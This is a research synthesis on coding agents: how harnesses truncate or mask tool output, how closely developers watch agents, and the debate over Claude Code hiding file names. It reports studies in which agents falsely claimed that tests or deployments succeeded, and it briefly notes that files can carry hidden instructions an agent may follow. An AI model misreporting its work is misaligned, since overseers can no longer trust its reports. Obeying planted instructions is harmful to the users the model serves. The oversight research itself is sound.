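All these shares describe what reached the model, which can be less than what the tool produced. The harness receives a command's full output, but if the output exceeds a length limit, the harness passes only part of it to the model, usually with a note that something is missing. In several terminal agents the limit is around 40,000 to 50,000 characters, or roughly 10,000 tokens. Some harnesses save the complete output to a file and give the model the file's location.

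Harnesses differ in which part of a long output they keep. Keeping only the beginning works for search results listed in order of relevance, but it would lose the summary at the end of a test run, so many harnesses keep both the beginning and the end. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes a scheme that does this to older tool results over a certain length and replaces the middle with a marker. If the first real error in a build log is halfway through, followed by hundreds of lines of errors it caused, it is in the part most likely to be cut.

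Truncation is easy to overlook, even for someone who inspects the requests. De Ridder reports that in the pi run with the larger context, the agent listed the project's 6,132 commits, one per line, and that all 52,662 characters of output went into the context. That is fewer than nine characters per commit. Each line has an identifier of at least seven characters, a space, a description and a line break, so the output cannot have included every commit. The harness had most likely already shortened it.

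Agents may not ask for the rest of a long response even when they can, according to *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026), an account of research by Petrova, Mazniak and State. They examined logs from a program that sits between coding agents and external tools and divides long responses into chunks. The agents, which included Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Aider, never requested a second chunk. In a separate experiment, the accuracy of the agents' answers depended on whether the first chunk contained the relevant content, and moving that content higher within the chunk did not make the answers more accurate. The logs concern external tools, so agents may behave differently with their built-in tools for reading files, where asking for a particular range of lines is routine.

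Most tool results are far too short for any of this to matter. In Copilot, a successful build typically added about 60 tokens to the context, and a failed one added a few hundred, seven or eight times as many. Truncation affects the rare very long outputs, which developers are also least likely to read in full.

A developer who suspects that the agent missed something will often run the same command again. The terminal then prints the full output, including any lines that the harness removed before the model received it. If the agent overlooked an error in the middle of that output, the rerun doesn't show whether the model ignored the line or never received it. The developer needs to correct the agent's reasoning if the model ignored the line, but if the harness removed it, it is enough to have the agent search the log for errors instead of printing it.

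## What developers look at: a study of 19 engineers and later evidence

Session logs don't show what a developer looked at, so researchers have to watch developers work or ask them. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft engineers use a coding agent on real projects and noted, among other things, whether they checked how the agent had gathered its context.

### Nineteen engineers and 33 issues

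Each engineer chose open issues from an open-source project they had already contributed to. They had about an hour to work on them with the agent in the Cursor editor, which ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together, the engineers sent 269 prompts on 33 issues. They dropped four issues for reasons unrelated to the agent and were satisfied with the final patch for 16 of the other 29.

Cursor showed the engineers three things. While the agent worked, a running trace listed its searches, the files it read and the commands it ran. When the agent finished, it usually wrote an explanation of its changes, and the editor displayed the changes as a diff. The researchers used the screen recordings to label what each engineer was doing.

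| What the engineers did | How often |
|---|---|
| Followed the agent while it ran | 84% of prompts |
| Went back over how the agent had gathered its context | 7% of responses |
| Reviewed the diff | 67% of responses that changed code |
| Reviewed the explanation | 31% of responses that changed code |

For 23% of prompts, following the agent live was the only check.

The 7% is how often the engineers returned to the agent's searches and file reads afterwards, not the share of the context they inspected. In most cases they had already watched those steps live, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that the live view was usually enough for the engineers to understand the agent's context gathering.

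That can't be true of the text the agent read, though it may be true of the agent's steps. The live view listed the files the agent read, but the study doesn't report how much of their contents anyone looked at. The 84% is also a generous count of attention, because the researchers used the same label for following the agent's steps and for just waiting until it finished.

The engineers could also know what was in those files from their own work on the code. They read existing code themselves in 24 of the 33 issues, and most had changed the same project within the previous three months. One noticed that a test command was running longer than usual and realised that the tests were failing before the agent detected the failure. Engineers who gave the agent such knowledge of the code succeeded on 14 of 22 issues, compared with two of seven for those who gave it only the issue text and error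 messages. These numbers are far too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that a developer's knowledge of the code matters.

The study's setting probably encouraged the engineers to watch the agent closely. They worked by remote control on a researcher's computer and thought aloud while the researcher listened, so they had little else to do while the agent ran. All of them worked for one company, which promotes AI tools to its staff, and only three had used Cursor before. Those three reviewed diffs about as often as the others but read explanations after only 18% of code-changing responses, compared with 35% for the others.

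### Watching less with experience

People who use agents regularly describe a different routine. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all but one of the 17 used agents several times a week. They rarely monitored an agent while it ran, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. They talked far more about reviewing the results afterwards.

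Developers took shortcuts even in that review. Some assumed that the agent had done what its plan said. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd. Developers also tended to trust the agent's use of libraries they didn't know. One developer spot-checked whether the agent's analysis had left out important files, the closest anyone in the study came to checking for missing material.

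Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that these developers could skip live monitoring because they gave the agent small tasks and soon had a result to look at. The contrast with the 84% is also partly due to different definitions, since the interviewees were describing deliberate monitoring, which wouldn't include waiting in front of the screen.

Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, recorded the screens of ten experienced developers in March 2026 to measure how they spent their time. The developers used GitHub Copilot, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, to add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 67,000 lines, in sessions of up to two hours and 15 minutes. The paper gives averages for four groups of participants. Weighted by group size, they come to about 19% of the session spent watching the agent work and about 4% looking at source code. Reviewing the agent's changes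 was a separate category, so the 4% covers the rest of the code, including files the agent had read.

Both figures are uncertain as measures of attention. A developer may leave the agent's panel open while looking elsewhere, or read without touching the mouse. But one participant reported, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." This developer passed 112 of the 136 tests, more than the average of any other group, and scored zero out of 14 when asked to explain the work. The five participants who explained their work best had spent about 27% of their time watching the agent, and the other five about 11%. With ten people, the difference could easily be chance, or the better developers may have been more curious.

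Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Claude Code usage data, on a much larger scale. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

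Anthropic takes the second trend as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent, letting it run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Some of them surely do, but an agent that has to ask for permission keeps stopping on its own, so a user who turns the requests off will need to interrupt more often even without watching more closely.

According to an automated classification, users interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or correct it in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17%. If the first reason is about equally common among new and experienced users, developers interrupt for that reason in roughly 2% to 3% of all turns. They often have little time to do so, since the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

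### Approval prompts

Claude Code originally asked by default before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mboizi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* that the agent could generally read files without asking. Approval figures therefore concern what the agent does, and a developer could approve every action without learning what the agent had read. They are still evidence of how people handle a long series of small checks.

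Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That rate alone proves little, because most of the commands are probably harmless and deserve approval. The article also reports stronger evidence from an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, but that doesn't easily explain why the refusal rate fell over a session.

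In auto mode, a classifier reviews each action in place of the user. When Anthropic tested it on the same commands, the classifier blocked 89% of them. The company made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans in August 2026. Before that change, a quarter of interactive sessions already started with the prompts switched off, so many users had already stopped reviewing actions through prompts.

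Auto mode may well be safer than a tired user clicking "approve". But its classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the developer's environment, so it isn't designed to catch an ordinary edit based on a misreading of the project.

Users are much more critical when the agent asks them to approve a plan, and they reject 39% of plans. They see a plan once, before the work starts, and can judge the whole approach. A plan can also reveal a misunderstanding that no single command would. People seem willing to look closely when they have something substantial to judge and aren't asked every few seconds.

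### What developers catch

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how developers respond to an agent's work, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted into public logging. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. After about 46% of turns, their next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

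Developers thus react to finished work about ten times as often as they stop work in progress. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users typically find errors only when they actively inspect the output. The high rate of pushback is evidence that many users do inspect it, at least by running the program to see whether it works.

Pushback is weaker evidence that users inspect the agent's work thoroughly. Users pushed back about as often in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all of the committed code as in other sessions. Yet an automated scanner found that commits from those sessions introduced 0.47 potential security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits that people wrote themselves. Differences between the projects may explain part of the gap. Still, a user can object to every second response over a misplaced button and never notice an unsafe database query.

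Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at what the objections were about. Their 20,574 sessions include 5,785 from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*, so the two studies aren't fully independent. Using a language model, they extracted 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. An episode could have more than one label. Two of the labels bear directly on oversight:

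- In 22.6% of episodes the agent misreported the status of its own work, for example by claiming that tests or a deployment had succeeded when the next turn showed otherwise.
- In 11.6% it misdiagnosed the project or the technical problem. The most common cause, at 41%, was that the agent acted before it had gathered enough information about the project.

The number of episodes per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share involving misreported status grew. Agents seem to be improving faster at the work than at describing it, which is a problem for developers who rely on the agent's closing summary.

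In most episodes, the log has no record of whether anyone solved the problem. Of the recorded solutions, 91% came after the developer objected and only 3% came from the agent correcting itself. These percentages cover errors that someone noticed and complained about in writing. If an agent overlooked a file and nobody found out, the session looks like a success. Tang and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases, so their 11.6% figure can't be used to estimate how often an agent works from the wrong material.

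When the agent works on a remote server, developers are even less likely to follow its work. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests, which are proposed changes awaiting a maintainer's decision. Each came from an issue that someone had assigned to Copilot's cloud agent, and each had a public session log. In 58% of the pull requests, nobody asked the agent for further work. When people did, the median was two rounds of requests. Maintainers merged 78% of the pull requests with such requests and 62% of those without.

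About 1,700 of the pull requests, or 22%, were merged without a request to the agent or an extra commit from a developer. Developers may still have checked them. Sohail and colleagues counted comments addressed to the agent, so their data don't distinguish a maintainer who read the entire log and found nothing wrong from one who merged the change without reading it.

### How long the reading would take

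One reason not to read what the agent read is its length. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the average turn had 8.8 model calls and lasted 4.3 minutes. After a tool result, the context typically grew by about 1,760 tokens, averaged over the two products. At that rate, 8.8 calls add about 15,500 tokens, or 11,600 words. A person reading at 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for prose, would need 48 minutes to read that, about 11 times as long as the turn lasted.

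This includes the model's own text, which makes up about 30% of the growth. We can estimate tool results alone from the previous section's figure for new text, which is about 1,270 tokens for each step that follows a tool result. The average turn has 7.8 such steps. Because the average is far from typical, the table also shows the median turn and the 90th-percentile turn, assuming that each step adds the same amount.

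| Turn | Steps after a tool result | Tokens of tool results | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 1,270 | 950 | 4 minutes |
| Average | 7.8 | 9,900 | 7,400 | 31 minutes |
| 90th percentile | 20 | 25,400 | 19,000 | 79 minutes |

These times are rough. They convert tokens to words at the rate for English, and code has fewer words per token. Reading speed also varies. A developer can skim a familiar file in seconds and then spend several minutes on ten lines of an unfamiliar one.

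A developer who skimmed at ten times normal reading speed could get through the tool results of the average turn in three minutes, and so could just about keep up while the agent worked. But they would have little time to think about what they read, and they would still have to review the diff. Reading everything is feasible for the median turn and may sometimes be worthwhile, but it isn't feasible for the longest turns, where the agent makes the most decisions alone.

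### The case for checking only the results

Many developers would say they don't need to read the file contents and command output in an agent's context, because they can review the diff and test the code that goes to users. They might add that nobody asks a colleague which files they read before making a change. One of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues looked at the plan and the outcome and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between." Another argued that developers could stop looking at the source code altogether if the tests captured everything the product was supposed to do.

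This makes sense because reading takes time that the developer could spend on better tests, and a mistake in what the agent read matters only if it affects the result. Better displays of the result can also reveal more than a line-by-line diff. In *Rasoi*, Sahni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 developers a tool that draws a map of the codebase after an agent's edit and highlights the parts the agent added, changed or removed. The developers used it for a week on their own projects.

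One developer had asked the agent to make an Android app more robust, and saw from the map that it had also removed a warning sound. Another had asked for a web application to be split into modules. The map contained no new modules, which made the developer suspicious before running the code, and the code turned out to be broken. A third discovered that the agent had failed to update the scripts that evaluated a machine-learning model. Training had appeared to run normally, with no error message to reveal the omission.

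Ten of the 12 said the tool made them more confident in their own understanding of the code, while only two said it made them trust the agent more. They mostly opened it after a large change or a failed debugging attempt, and did not want to watch it continuously. Developers are willing to check an agent's work when they have a decision to make, and the way Claude Code users treat plans and permission prompts fits this pattern. However, the study had no comparison group, and nine of the participants were graduate students.

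The comparison with a colleague is less convincing. A colleague remembers the project from one month to the next and will usually mention that the documentation looked out of date. If a colleague's change causes trouble later, the team can ask that colleague about it. If an agent wrote the change, the team has to ask the developer who submitted it. One interviewee in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues read every line because other teams made decisions that relied on the interviewee's knowledge of how the code worked. The participant who passed 112 tests without looking at any files could not have answered those teams' questions.

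Checking results also works better for some kinds of error than others. Ark, in the first section, may have missed one use of the function it was renaming because it never opened a relevant file. The argument for checking only results is fairly strong in this case, since a more complete set of tests would have caught the mistake no matter what the agent had read. But in an old project with few tests, the developer would have to remember that another module used the function.

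A stale document is harder to catch. Suppose a shop's repository contains two descriptions of its refund policy, and the agent reads the older one, which allows refunds for 30 days instead of the current 14. It then writes both code and tests using the 30-day limit. The diff is tidy and every test passes, because the tests repeat the mistake in the code. Adding more tests based on the same document won't help. A reviewer who knows the policy will spot the wrong number, and one who doesn't could still be alerted by a line showing that the agent had read `refunds-2023.md`. The developer who wanted to stop reading source code had thought of this problem, and insisted that people must review the test cases and take full responsibility for them.

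A misreported test run is the easiest of the three to deal with, provided the developer doesn't take the agent's word for it. The output of the test command is much better evidence than the model's own statement in a closing summary that "All tests pass", and a fresh run on the developer's machine or the project's own server is better still. Some interviewees told the agent to run the tests and show them the results, which works only if they look at the output itself. The developers studied by Tang and colleagues complained of false reports often enough that checking is worth the minute it takes.

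What the agent reads also matters for security, because files can contain instructions that the developer has never seen and that the agent may follow.

For most changes, then, checking the results is a sensible use of a developer's limited time, as long as the agent didn't write all the tests and someone other than the agent confirms that they pass. This works least well when the code and the tests are based on the same mistaken source. Reading all the tool results to find that source would take half an hour for an average turn, but if the harness shows the file names, a developer could read a list of the results in seconds. The average turn has 10.8 tool calls, so a list with one line for each would fit on a screen.

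## Claude Code's decision to hide file names

Until January 2026, Claude Code showed the name of each file as it read it, along with the number of lines, according to the software company Tessl. By default, users now see a line such as "Read 3 files". The change started an argument between Anthropic and some of its users over how much developers need to see of what an agent reads.

### From version 2.1.20 to a new verbose mode

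Version 2.1.20 of Claude Code, released on 27 January 2026, hid file names by combining file reads and searches into summary lines, which a user could expand with a keystroke. Anthropic never announced this change in its changelog. In the entry for 2.1.20, Anthropic mentions only that "collapsed read/search groups" switch from present to past tense when they finish, and no entry from the previous two weeks mentions these groups.

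Users objected on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team discussed the objections with them and changed "verbose mode", a setting that had shown the model's reasoning and much else. It now showed file paths and search patterns, and the rest moved to a separate view that opens with Ctrl+O. One user reported that this worked as of version 2.1.39, released on 10 February.

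The next day, the user WXLCKNO posted *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down* (2026) to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where it drew at least 393 comments. Cherny, replying there as bcherny, wrote that the team had used the shorter display internally for over a month and that most users preferred it, but "we missed the mark for a subset of our users".

Much of the discussion was confused because "verbose" now had two meanings. People who wanted only the file names assumed that verbose mode would still flood them with output, and Cherny repeatedly told them that it wouldn't. Verbose mode no longer gave the full output to people who had wanted it, including one whose scripts logged it. Claude Code's on-screen hint still described Ctrl+O as the key for "verbose output". Cherny agreed that the team probably should have renamed the setting.

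On 17 February, version 2.1.45 restored part of the old display. While the agent reads or searches, the current file or search pattern appears beneath the summary line.

### The defaults in November 2026

Anthropic has kept the summary lines. Its current documentation explains how to expand a collapsed tool result, and the changelog entries from 30 October to 10 November 2026 list no change that restores the file names. An unofficial patch called *Show File in Collapsed Read* restores them. According to its description, Claude Code shows the names while the agent works and discards them when the line collapses.

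A user can choose between four views:

| View | How to open it | What it shows of the agent's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | `/focus` | A one-line summary of all tool calls |
| Default | | A count, plus the current file while the agent is reading |
| Verbose | `/config verbose=true` | File paths and search patterns |
| Transcript | Ctrl+O | Detailed tool use, with the option to print all tool output in full |

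Calls to external tools also collapse by default into lines such as "Called slack 3 times". Anthropic documents this behavior in its table of keyboard shortcuts. A user who knows about verbose output has to turn it on only once, because it is a personal option in the settings menu.

Cursor goes further in hiding file reads. In the forum thread *New version hides agent tool call details in defiance of setting*, a user complained that the "Detailed" display setting still didn't show everything. The reply was that this setting lists edits and terminal commands individually, but always folds file reads and searches into a line such as "Explored 5 tools". Users can click the line to expand it, but no display density setting keeps it open. Cursor's running trace still listed the files when Kumar and colleagues watched engineers use it for their 2025 study.

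Unlike Claude Code, the open-source terminal agent Qwen Code shows detailed tool output by default, according to Qwen's *Compact Mode Design*, which compares the two programs. Users who want less detail can switch to a compact mode. Ctrl+O changes the view in both programs, but Qwen Code saves the choice for later sessions, while Claude Code opens a temporary view.

### The case for a shorter display

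Cherny mainly argues that agents now do too much to list. When Claude Code first came out, its model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February 2026 it often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes for days. A terminal has little space and only one font size, so a full log can make it hard to find the edits and commands that a user most needs to check.

The numbers support this for long runs. The average turn in Zhu and colleagues' sessions works out at about 150 tool calls an hour. At one line per call, that would fill three 50-line screens in an hour and 24 in an eight-hour run.

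Attention also fades over a long series of similar items, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. A developer who gets used to scrolling past file names may scroll past an unwanted deletion too. The engineers in the Cursor study rarely reviewed what the agent had read after it finished, so a permanent list of file names might have helped them little.

Cherny's claim that most users preferred the new display is harder to assess, because the testing took place inside Anthropic and Cherny gave no figures. A product manager in the discussion warned that designers who don't understand why users value information can easily mistake hiding it for an improvement. But the complaint may well have come from a minority. The GitHub issue had 184 reactions when the patch's developer checked, while a request for Claude Code to support `AGENTS.md` files had 2,550 upvotes.

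### The case for file names

Developers can see the details with one keystroke, but they need a reason to look. A wrong file name is often the first sign that something needs checking, and "Read 3 files" looks the same whether the agent opened the right files or the wrong ones.

The commenter btown, a chief technology officer who works across a large codebase, said that files containing the word "payment" may belong to different parts of a business, and that the agent picks the wrong part at least once a day. To catch this mistake, btown wants to see the file names in the first three seconds, before moving on to another task, often in a second Claude session.

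Other users described similar habits. One used to interrupt as soon as the agent opened the wrong memory file. Another watched for the agent searching an entire directory tree for information it had lost to compaction, because the user could often just supply the answer. Stopping the agent early also saves the tokens it would have used on the wrong files.

The live file name added in version 2.1.45 helps these users only while they are looking at the screen. The finished line shows only the count, so a developer who returns from a meeting and wants to know what the agent has read has to open the transcript, unless they turned on verbose mode beforehand.

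The change removed a function for ctoth, who runs technology at an accessibility company and uses a screen reader. A sighted user can skip output that doesn't matter, but a screen reader speaks every line in order. ctoth wanted the file names without the reasoning and subagent transcripts that came with verbose mode. Cherny answered that verbose mode now did this. That was slightly premature, since Cherny told another user that the full subagent output would not be removed until the following day's release.

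Claude Code now has a screen reader mode, but in most sessions that mode uses the older way of drawing the screen, which lacks the newer one's mouse support. Users in those sessions can't click a summary line to expand it, so verbose mode remains the obvious way to hear the file names.

Some users also raised security concerns. espeed had noticed Claude Code reading an SSH key, a file that can give access to other computers, and reported it to Anthropic in January 2026. Without the file name on the screen, espeed would not have known the extent of the problem. Another commenter objected that anyone who depends on spotting one line in a large amount of output was never secure, and that an agent could read the key through an innocent-looking test script anyway. The objection is right about prevention, since a sandbox that blocks access to the key protects it far better than a watchful user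 does. But espeed did discover a real problem by seeing the file name, and the file count would have hidden it.

The two sides' demands conflict less than they seem to. The unofficial patch adds the file names in brackets to the existing summary line. If the agent has read more than three files, the line shows the last name and the number of others. This takes up almost no extra space, and all the names would usually fit because a typical turn has only a couple of tool calls. Long runs are harder because some summary is unavoidable and the last file name may not be the one that matters.

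### What each level of detail reveals

Several people in the discussion asked what anyone was supposed to do with a count alone. Cherny replied that the team didn't want to hide everything, and might hide more as models improve, but he gave no example of how a count could help. A count does have some use. In a hypothetical case, a developer asks an agent to fix how tax is rounded on customers' invoices, and the faulty function is near the end of `billing/invoice.ts`, a 900-line file.

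| Level | What the developer sees | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Count | An edit with no "Read" line before it | The agent has not opened any file in this turn |
| File names | `payroll/tax.ts` | The agent is looking at employees' taxes |
| Line ranges | `billing/invoice.ts`, lines 1–200 | The agent has not reached the faulty function |
| Full contents | A comment giving amounts in euros, though the code now uses cents | The agent has read something false |

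A developer learns the most from a file count when it is unusually low or high, and almost nothing from it on ordinary turns. If the agent answers a question about the code without reading any files, it may be relying on an outdated copy. If it reads 60 files for a one-line fix, it is probably lost.

File names are the easiest way to notice that the agent is in the wrong part of a project, but the developer has to know the project. Someone new to this codebase might think `payroll/tax.ts` is a sensible place to look. File names also don't show how much of a file the agent read.

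The line counts in Claude Code's old display partly filled that gap. A developer who knows the length of `invoice.ts` could tell from "200 lines" that the agent had read only part of it, though not which part. At least one commenter asked for this information. A line range would show which part the agent read and needs only a few more characters.

A misleading comment, an outdated value or a hidden instruction is visible only in the full text of what the agent read. Reading all of it takes far too long, but a developer with a specific suspicion can search it. In Claude Code's fullscreen display, pressing Ctrl+O and then `[` prints the whole conversation to the terminal with all tool output expanded, and the developer can then search for a term such as "euro". However, if a user closes a session after compaction and resumes it later, scrolling back stops at the compaction, and the earlier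 messages are only in the stored log.

The model's reasoning sometimes shows that the agent should have read something else, which none of the four levels shows directly. One user often saw the model write that it needed to look at several things to understand a problem, and then not look at them. With both the reasoning and the file names on the screen, the user could notice the omission and tell the agent to look. Claude Code has since stopped showing the reasoning by default as well, "since most people don't look at it", as Cherny explained in a later discussion. Making this comparison now requires changing one setting to see the names and another to see the reasoning.

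## Removing old tool results: the JetBrains experiment

Researchers can test whether an agent needs all the text in its context window by removing some of it and checking whether the agent still solves its tasks. Most who have done this wanted to save money. Lindenbauer and colleagues at JetBrains, whose preliminary runs produced the 84% figure, compared three versions of an agent: one that keeps everything, one that discards old tool results and one that summarises old steps.

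### The masking rule and its results

Their method of discarding results, called observation masking, keeps the model's reasoning and tool calls but replaces each tool result with a placeholder once it is more than M steps old. They set M to 10. At step t, the model's context contains the full results of steps t − 10 to t − 1, and a line such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity." in place of each earlier result. At step 30, for example, the context still shows that the model opened a certain file at step 5 and what it wrote about the file at step 6, but none of the file's contents.

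In a long run, this removes most of the text. If steps were as large as those in the preliminary runs, the context after 50 steps would hold 12,000 tokens of tool results instead of 60,000. Tool results would fall from 84% of the context to about half, not counting the starting prompt.

In the summary version, a language model summarizes the oldest 21 steps whenever 31 have accumulated and leaves the latest ten unchanged. Compaction in commercial products works similarly.

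Lindenbauer and colleagues ran all three versions in SWE-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 250 steps per task. They used only models from 2025 and ran two of them both with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Solved, everything kept | Solved, old results masked | Solved, old steps summarised | Change in cost with masking |
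|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | −51% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | −10% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | −53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | −56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | −57% |

Masking at least halved the cost in four of the five configurations. In the fifth, Qwen3-32B with thinking, the median run had only 15 steps, so there was little to mask, and the comparison is a weak test of removing old tool results.

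With masking, the solve rate rose in three configurations and fell in two. Only the four-point drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and five comparisons would produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time even if masking had no effect. But summarizing lowered the same configuration's solve rate by nine points, which is far too much to be chance, so this model probably did need some of its older context. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that both methods save money without significantly lowering the solve rate, which isn't true of this configuration. Small losses are also possible in the other four configurations. For Qwen3-32B without thinking, the 95% interval runs from a loss of five points to a gain of one.

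The ten-step window worked best among the sizes that Lindenbauer and colleagues tried with SWE-agent, but in OpenHands it made the agent perform much worse on a sample of 50 tasks. With a 58-step window in OpenHands, masking did as well as summaries. The researchers suspect that OpenHands needs a longer window because it keeps failed attempts in the history, which SWE-agent deletes.

### Newer tests

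*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a different rule. The harness waits until the context fills 85% of the window, then replaces large older tool results with short stubs. The researchers varied the window size and ran each setting once on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Old results removed, 32,000-token window | Old results removed, 64,000 | Old results removed, 128,000 | Everything kept, 128,000 |
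|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 20.6% | 23.4% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 43.0% | 45.4% | 44.4% | 40.2% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 51.4% | 63.8% | 65.2% | 59.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 64.4% | 69.0% | 68.6% | 67.4% |

Removing old results raised the solve rate by less than three percentage points on average with the largest window. Fan and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to avoiding overflow, because an agent that keeps everything has to stop when its window is full. These agents had to stop in 9% of runs with a 128,000-token window and in 79% with a 32,000-token window. With the 32,000-token window, they solved only 6% to 13% of the tasks.

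The last two columns are weak evidence about whether agents need old results, since most runs at 128,000 tokens presumably never reached the 85% mark and so kept everything. The first three columns are more useful. Agents with half the window lost much more old text and still solved about as many tasks, so they could spare a lot of it. At a quarter of the window, all four models solved fewer tasks, and the largest Nemotron's score fell by almost 14 points.

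*Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested the original ten-step rule on 201 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The solve rate fell by 0.5 points for Qwen3.6-27B and rose by 2.0 for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Neither change means much, because two evaluations of the same agent differed by 1.6 points.

Whether masking saved money depended on the price of cached tokens. Masking made runs 19% to 25% cheaper if all input tokens cost the same, but 87% to 116% more expensive if cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. In the price lists that Yang and colleagues cite, cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price or less. Under the ten-step rule, every new step replaces another old result with a placeholder, and the server then has to recompute everything after it instead of reusing the cache. The halving of costs at JetBrains may therefore not carry over to current products. Cheap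 caching also gives vendors a reason to leave old tool results in the window whether or not the agent still needs them, so a high share of tool results is poor evidence that the agent is using them.

Removing old tool results can also clearly hurt performance. Zou and colleagues kept only the latest three results when testing two small models with 4 billion parameters each. The share of tasks solved fell from 27.5% to 17.6% for SWE-Master-4B and from 14.5% to 12.2% for Qwen3-4B. Their agents edit a file by quoting the existing code exactly, so an agent may need to fetch the code again if it is no longer in the context window.

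### No longer needed or never relied on

On average, agents can often do without their old tool results. They may still have relied on those results earlier, because the ten-step rule keeps each one in the model's context for ten successive calls before the harness removes it.

The earlier hypothetical case of the agent that read an outdated refund policy shows the difference. Suppose the agent opens `refunds-2023.md` at step 3 and writes the 30-day limit into the code at step 6, and the document is removed from the context window at step 14. Removing it may not affect the rest of the run, because the limit is already in the code, but the whole change depends on that document.

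In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues tested how much this early reading matters by varying when they deleted text. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in two harnesses on 100 tasks and deleted between 25% and 100% of the model's reasoning, of the tool results, or of whole steps. In half of the 84 evaluations, they left the text in the context window for two steps before deleting it. In the other half, they deleted it before the next call, so the model never saw the deleted part of a tool result. The solve rate fell significantly in five of the 42 evaluations with the delay and in 19 of the 42 without it. With only 100 tasks, the evaluations could easily have missed smaller losses, but the contrast suggests that the model often gets what it needs from a tool result within a couple of steps.

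The agent can restate a tool result in its own words, which masking leaves in the context window, or write the content directly into an edit, which is saved on disk. This may be why deleting tool results did more harm in these runs than deleting the reasoning, which usually made no difference.

*Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) draws on a manual inspection of 100 agent runs to distinguish three kinds of information: useless information, which never mattered to the task; redundant information, which appears elsewhere in the context window; and expired information, which was needed at an earlier step but no longer is. An agent may succeed without any of these, so one can't tell from an unchanged solve rate which kind the harness removed.

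Search results often expire in this way. In *TraceLite*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that searching for and inspecting code made up 70% of the tool calls of an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna. On 100 tasks, they gave the agent the code location found by an earlier search but left out the search itself. It solved 78 tasks, compared with 77 when it did its own searching and kept the full history. The agent didn't need the search results to make the repair, but a search was still needed to find the location. A reviewer who suspects that the same bug occurs elsewhere would also want to see those results.

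Agents also replace some of what they lose. In the test by Yang and colleagues, masking added about three file reads and two searches per run for Qwen3.6-27B. When they repeated the test in SWE-agent, masking increased the average run from 92 steps to 116. In the experiments of Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues, deleting tool results after the two-step delay raised the share of reads that were repeats to as much as 7.5 times its normal level. If an agent reopens a file because the text was removed, the removal changed what the agent did, so it relied on that text in the sense used here, even if it still solves the task. A file is usually still on disk, but the agent can't always reproduce the output of a command it ran before changing the code.

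Fan and colleagues also gave some agents a tool for retrieving the removed results. In 36 of the 64 settings with this tool, no agent ever called it, and having it didn't improve the solve rate. This is only weak evidence that the agents didn't need the removed text, because they could also reopen a file with their ordinary tools.

### Cutting output before the model reads it

A harness can also shorten a tool result before the model first sees it. GitHub tried this in Copilot with RTK, a program that condenses the output of shell commands. According to GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality*, the agent sometimes reopened the original output or reran the command when the missing text mattered. On average, tasks used more tokens and took longer, while the completion rate held steady. GitHub limits this finding to its own configuration and benchmarks.

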